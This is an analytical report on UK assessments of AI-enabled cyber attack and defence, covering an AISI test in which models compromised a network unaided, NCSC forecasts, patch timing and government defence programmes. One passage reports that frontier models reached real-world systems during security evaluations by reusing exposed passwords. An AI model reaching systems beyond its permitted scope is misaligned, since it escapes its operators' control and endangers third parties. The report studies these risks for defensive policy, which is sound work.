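Most of these limits make the result look worse for defenders than it is. The misconfiguration is partly an exception. It let the attacker further in, but AISI made it despite having five months and specialist help, and a busy company is likely to have made several such mistakes.

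AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a better set-up could get more out of them, but it is doubtful for real attacks. These could be less successful than AISI measured if the model's safeguards are on or a defender cuts off its access.

The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It warned against taking the test as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But Haigh thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks, KBY Technologies reports, particularly those that fail to meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This is the digital divide again, with the two standards roughly marking where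 it falls. The claim is still hard to judge without the size of the vulnerable group, because "perhaps likely" greatly understates the risk if "a proportion" means one network in a hundred.

The NCSC also said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. It expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so that lag would put the date between March and May 2027. This could be too early, because AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with earlier models used narrow tasks, and a model that matches the frontier on single steps may still fall behind over a long chain of them.

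### Why one attack would not refute "unlikely"

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 and said skilled attackers would need to stay in the loop. In Zero Energy, the models broke in without human help. That does not quite contradict the forecast, because a real attacker must also get past defenders and then do something with the access. AISI says its results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm. The Chinese campaign does not settle the question either, because the model ran most of the intrusion but people still did some of it. Still, Zero Energy removes much of the technical reason for thinking that attackers need a skilled human throughout.

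If criminals carry out a fully automated advanced attack in 2027, that alone will be weak evidence that the NCSC was wrong to give it about a three in ten chance. The same applies to a single outcome of its "highly likely" forecasts.

Several such surprises would be stronger evidence that the analysts' probabilities were too low. If three independent events each had a 30% chance, the chance of all three happening would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because many of them will fail together if models improve faster than the analysts expect. The May 2025 assessment included a sensible warning that "technical surprise is likely", but this does not help a reader identify which of the other judgements to distrust.

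By contrast, a single event would count heavily against a "remote chance" judgement, because the term means a probability of 5% or less. The NCSC judged that there was a remote chance of everyone having AI for cyber defence by 2027.

### If best practice is not enough

Zero Energy is a bigger problem for Horne's advice than for the forecasts. He tells organisations to get the fundamentals right, and on 24 November the NCSC wrote that "building strong foundations has never mattered more". A week later AISI reported that, in every run they completed, two models had broken into a network that followed many best practices. A director could reasonably ask why the company should spend millions on reaching a standard that models can defeat for $168.

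Part of the answer is that Zero Energy left out some of the fundamentals on Horne's list, including monitoring and the ability to respond. The NCSC says that attacks like these would likely be detectable. Its advice after the test puts less emphasis on keeping every attacker out. It wants organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, which gives even a skilled model fewer ways in, and to install fixes on the remaining exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". It also wants them to remove any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that the system may already be compromised.

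Detection only helps if someone acts on it in time. If an attack began at 6pm on a Friday and moved as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, it would be over by 11:20pm. At the median pace, it would finish at about 9:30am on Saturday. A bank has staff on duty at those hours, but a district council or a small manufacturer may not, and basic controls alone will not provide those staff.

The NCSC had recommended the fundamentals only against "many of the commodity attacks" of today, and so far that claim has held. It will be harder to rely on if the agency is right about open models, because Zero Energy-style attacks would then be cheap and widely available, making them commodity attacks too. Horne's advice would still reduce the number of organisations that fall to simpler attacks, and it would slow some of the better ones. AISI could measure that delay by running Zero Energy again with a security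 team on duty.

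## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Six weeks later the agency said in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". The two statements are compatible, because Chismon was comparing how freely each side can use AI, while the review was about the position each side starts from.

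### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

British officials have described three different gaps since 2024. In his December 2024 speech, Horne warned of a widening gap between the threat the country faces and its defences. In the May 2025 assessment, the digital divide is between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that do not. Chismon described a gap between how freely attackers and defenders can use AI.

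Any of these can grow while the others shrink. If every British organisation improved at the same rate, the digital divide would stay the same, but the country would still fall behind if attackers improved faster. A company can also protect an old server from AI agents without using AI, by disconnecting it from the internet. Chismon could therefore be right about AI even if national defences were catching up. A survey showing that small firms install fixes more slowly than banks would be evidence of the digital divide, but not of which side AI favours.

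### The case for defenders

Defenders have an advantage because the attack takes place on their systems. According to Martin, the NCSC reasons in the 2026 review that defenders own or operate these systems, can monitor and change them, and can "define acceptable behaviour".

A retailer, for example, may know that its payroll server should exchange data only with its bank and its staff records. It can block every other connection and set an alarm for any attempt to make one. An intruder doesn't know the rule and may set off the alarm with the first connection it tries. This works even if the retailer can't recognise an AI agent and doesn't have one of its own.

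AI can make this kind of work cheaper. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. AISI tried the first of these in a two-week exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which its staff used frontier models to look for set-up mistakes in its own cloud systems.

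The NCSC said defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on direction, investment and disciplined adoption, which is a lot to require. The supermarkets owned their refrigeration controllers and could have changed the default passwords at any time, but had not. Many organisations also rent technology from suppliers who don't let them monitor or alter it. Horne's complaint about "tech on the cheap" is in effect that many defenders have not paid for the advantage they could have.

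### The case for attackers

Chismon began his argument in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker mostly has to answer technical questions, such as whether an exploit exists for a certain flaw.

Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI suits attackers' questions because they have clear answers, such as whether an exploit works or whether malware "calls home" (contacts the attacker's server). An AI agent can therefore try something, see that it failed and try again without asking anyone. Defenders often have no comparable signal. A night without alerts may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that the intruder is well hidden.

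Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders can disrupt the live systems they are trying to protect. Chismon gives the examples of a fix that takes down the VPN, the secure connection that staff use to reach the company network from outside, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused this kind of failure on a very large scale, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate.

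Even a sound defensive decision can interrupt a service. Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that officials took systems at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November 2026, as a precaution after a cyberattack that may have involved AI. They had to weigh a certain disruption against a possible worse one. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, and concluded that a person must make such decisions and answer for them.

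His argument is convincing for emergency action on live systems, but it does not cover everything either side does. Once inside a network, attackers also lack clear signals, because an agent that still has access cannot tell whether anyone is watching it. And some defensive work has a clear measure of success. If a model reports a flaw in a program, the program's developers can write an exploit and run it on a spare copy. If the exploit works, the flaw is real. If it fails after the fix, and the program still passes its other tests, the fix is probably good. None of this touches a live system, so defenders can use AI to find flaws almost as freely as attackers can.

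### Five tests for automating a defensive action

Chismon suggested that organisations start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. He offered five tests for judging riskier uses: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

Suppose that a supplier releases an urgent fix for a VPN at 2am, and a water company has to decide whether an AI agent may install it at once. The company's on-call engineers use the VPN to check pumping stations from home. On a plain reading of the five names, the tests would come out roughly like this:

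| Test | Question | The water company's VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems and people does the action affect? | One device, but everyone who works remotely |
| Impact | How much harm would a mistake do? | Engineers would have to drive to the pumping stations |
| Criticality | How much depends on the system? | A great deal, since the engineers keep the water running |
| Predictability | How sure is the result? | Fairly sure, though the supplier has not tested the fix with this company's settings |
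| Reversibility | How easily can someone undo it? | Not easily, if the staff who would undo it connect through the same VPN |

Based on these answers, the company should wake an engineer before letting the agent act. But it could also buy a second VPN device. The agent would then update one device, check that engineers could still log in, and then update the other. A mistake would affect fewer people and be easy to undo. The tests are probably more useful for prompting redesigns like this than for deciding yes or no.

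All five concern the harm from acting, so the company also has to estimate the harm from waiting. Suppose the fix has a 2% chance of breaking the VPN, which would cost £50,000, and an engineer would catch the problem if the company waited until morning. Installing the fix automatically then has an expected cost of £1,000. If a break-in would cost £5 million, waiting is worse once the chance of a break-in overnight exceeds 1 in 5,000. AI raises that chance by helping attackers write exploits sooner, so an organisation that was right to leave such decisions to people in 2023 may have good reason to automate them in 2026.

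Managers may still hesitate, for the reason behind Chismon's joke. They would get the angry phone call if their agent broke the VPN, but could blame the attacker if they waited and were attacked.

### Why finding flaws helps both sides

The same search for flaws can protect a system or expose it, depending on what happens next:

1. Someone uses an AI model to look for flaws in a widely used program. Its developers can do this, and so can attackers, especially if the code is public.
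2. If attackers find a flaw first, they have a zero-day and can use it until somebody notices. If the developers find it first, they can write a fix while attackers know nothing about it.
3. The developers release the fix, and attackers use AI to work back from it to an exploit.
4. Owners install the fix, and attackers search for those who have not.

AI speeds up most of this process for both sides, which is why Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes the same capability as a help to defenders and a threat to their response time. It helps the owners in the last step less, because they may be waiting for a test, a quiet weekend or permission.

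Suppose exploits used to appear 20 days after a fix and now appear after two. An organisation that installs every fix within a day is protected before the exploit appears in both cases. One that takes 30 days used to be exposed for 10 days per flaw and is now exposed for 28. If AI also raises the number of fixes from 10 to 30 a month, the slow organisation's exposure rises from 100 flaw-days a month (10 flaws for 10 days each) to 840 (30 flaws for 28 days each). The fast organisation benefits from the extra fixes, because developers have removed 20 more flaws a month that attackers might otherwise have found first.

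The patch figures in Horne's November 2026 speech are hard to read as good or bad news, because they count the fixes that developers released, and nobody is safer until system owners install them. Horne took the hundreds of fixes in single updates, and the thousand or more in a month for the kernel, or core, of Linux, as a sign that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever".

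They also overstate the work involved. A single new version of the Linux kernel contains many fixes, so a company does not install a thousand of them one by one. Linux's developers also give a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, which raises the count. But a larger update changes more code, so a careful company has more to test before installing it.

An attack's speed matters less than it seems if the computer's owner has already installed the fix. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) is sceptical of using AI to fight AI, and notes that attacks were spreading by themselves long before AI agents. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 passed from computer to computer without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used to spread, and computers with the fix were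 safe from that method however fast the ransomware moved. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because WannaCry tried the same exploit everywhere and one fix was enough to stop it spreading, whereas an AI agent can look for a different way into each network.

### What the government is building

The government has begun using AI to find flaws in its own systems and plans to extend the search to the rest of the economy.

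| Programme | Purpose | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project DROMOS | Finding flaws in government software | £24 million to expand the work | Two pilots have reported; expansion under way |
| NERV Centre | Finding flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy | £70 million | Planned |
| Cyber Shield | A national network of defensive AI agents | £60 million for the first phase | In development |

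Martin reports that Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and that the government then extended it to live systems. It examined 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) across 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings. One flaw might have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service that officials have not named. The government told reporters that it had fixed every critical vulnerability and had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

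The total alone is a poor measure of how exposed the government was. Chapman notes that the government has published no breakdown by severity or department. The average is about two and a half findings per repository, but a finding could be anything from a way into a benefits system to a minor configuration flaw. It is also unclear how many of the less serious findings remain unfixed. In October, the government claimed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to have "identified and addressed" over 1,000 vulnerabilities, but later in the same notice it called them "potential" vulnerabilities.

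Earlier government hackathons with frontier models had also found flaws quickly, turning up more than 400 (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). Some of these may be among the 1,352, so the totals should not be added. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that AI was finding flaws in government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*).

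DROMOS is good evidence that defenders can use AI for the task where Chismon's objections are weakest. It provides little evidence about the equipment that worries Horne most, because searching a repository helps only if someone can correct the code and install the new version, which nobody can do for much legacy technology.

The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre would build on the NCSC's existing projects to look for flaws beyond government. The NCSC cannot order companies to fix anything, so if the centre found flaws faster than their owners fixed them, it would mostly add to the list of unfixed flaws.

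Cyber Shield is the most ambitious of the three. The NCSC is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Futurescot. The NCSC is to supply the platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build agents that work inside organisations across the country. Horne said it would bring AI agents into "machine speed cyber defence at a national scale".

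That is hard to reconcile with Chismon's warning, weeks earlier, that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. The agency has reduced the conflict by limiting the first phase to detecting and blocking attacks. Blocking is riskier than detection, where a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. A wrong block is the firewall mistake in Chismon's example, and a national platform could repeat it in thousands of organisations at once, so reach will be the hardest of his five tests for Cyber Shield to pass.

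The three sums total £154 million, less than the direct costs Jaguar Land Rover reported from a single attack. Preventing a few attacks would justify the spending, but neither NERV nor Cyber Shield has prevented any yet.

### How quickly owners install fixes

AI's ability to find flaws will help defenders more than attackers if most system owners install fixes before exploits appear. Testing this would require knowing, for each serious flaw, how long owners took to install the fix and how long attackers took to start using the flaw. The NERV Centre could collect the installation times by repeatedly scanning internet-facing systems.

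The average time to install a fix doesn't show how many systems remain exposed. If 95% of 200,000 exposed systems had the fix within a day, 10,000 would still be open, and an AI agent could find them easily. Defenders would be winning if the number left open shrank from one flaw to the next and break-ins through known vulnerabilities fell with it. If attackers moved to zero-days instead, which have no fix yet, faster installation would have worked but would no longer determine whether defenders were winning.

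### Whether defenders can automate safely

Chismon himself called safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and in October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its published list of research problems. Defenders also have reason to be cautious about frontier models. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A company that lets an agent change its network needs to know that the agent will stay within its permissions.

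AISI's current ranges cannot settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Zero Energy had no real users, so a defensive agent could win by disconnecting everything. A fair test would set an AI defender against an AI attacker on a network with simulated staff doing their jobs, and count the hours of work lost as well as the break-ins. Cyber Shield could add evidence by first letting its agents only recommend actions, while analysts recorded which recommendations would have caused an outage.

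The trial would have to be large, because the worst mistakes are rare. If an agent took a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, a trial of 1,000 actions would include no such action about 90% of the time. The NCSC would need roughly 30,000 actions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. The result would apply only to networks and attacks like those in the trial.

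### Who has the best models

Defenders gain if they can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in selling its models to defenders, but the idea is sound if the window lasts long enough for them to fix the flaws.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier seems to be getting shorter. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested in 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag was longer on cyber ranges, which are closer to real attacks than narrow tasks are. Some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes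 the agency's finding that attackers also use "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

Whether four months is enough again depends on how quickly owners install fixes. If developers get a new model in January and release fixes by March, an organisation that installs them in April is ahead of an attacker who gets an equivalent model in May, but one that waits until August gets no benefit from the developers' head start.

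British defenders also depend on foreign companies for this access. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly" be critical to cyber resilience for the coming decade. A commentary published by RUSI argues that human experts cannot substitute for the new tools, and that the UK, particularly its government and critical infrastructure, will have to use them without becoming dependent on their suppliers.

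The best evidence on whether early access helps defenders would come from the flaws that attackers use. For each flaw, investigators could check whether defenders with early access to a model had already found it, and whether a fix was available before the attack. If defenders had usually found the flaws in time, early access would be working, and the remaining problem would be getting fixes installed. If attackers kept using flaws that the defenders' models had missed, or that attackers had found first with stolen access, early access would help defenders much less than OpenAI suggests.
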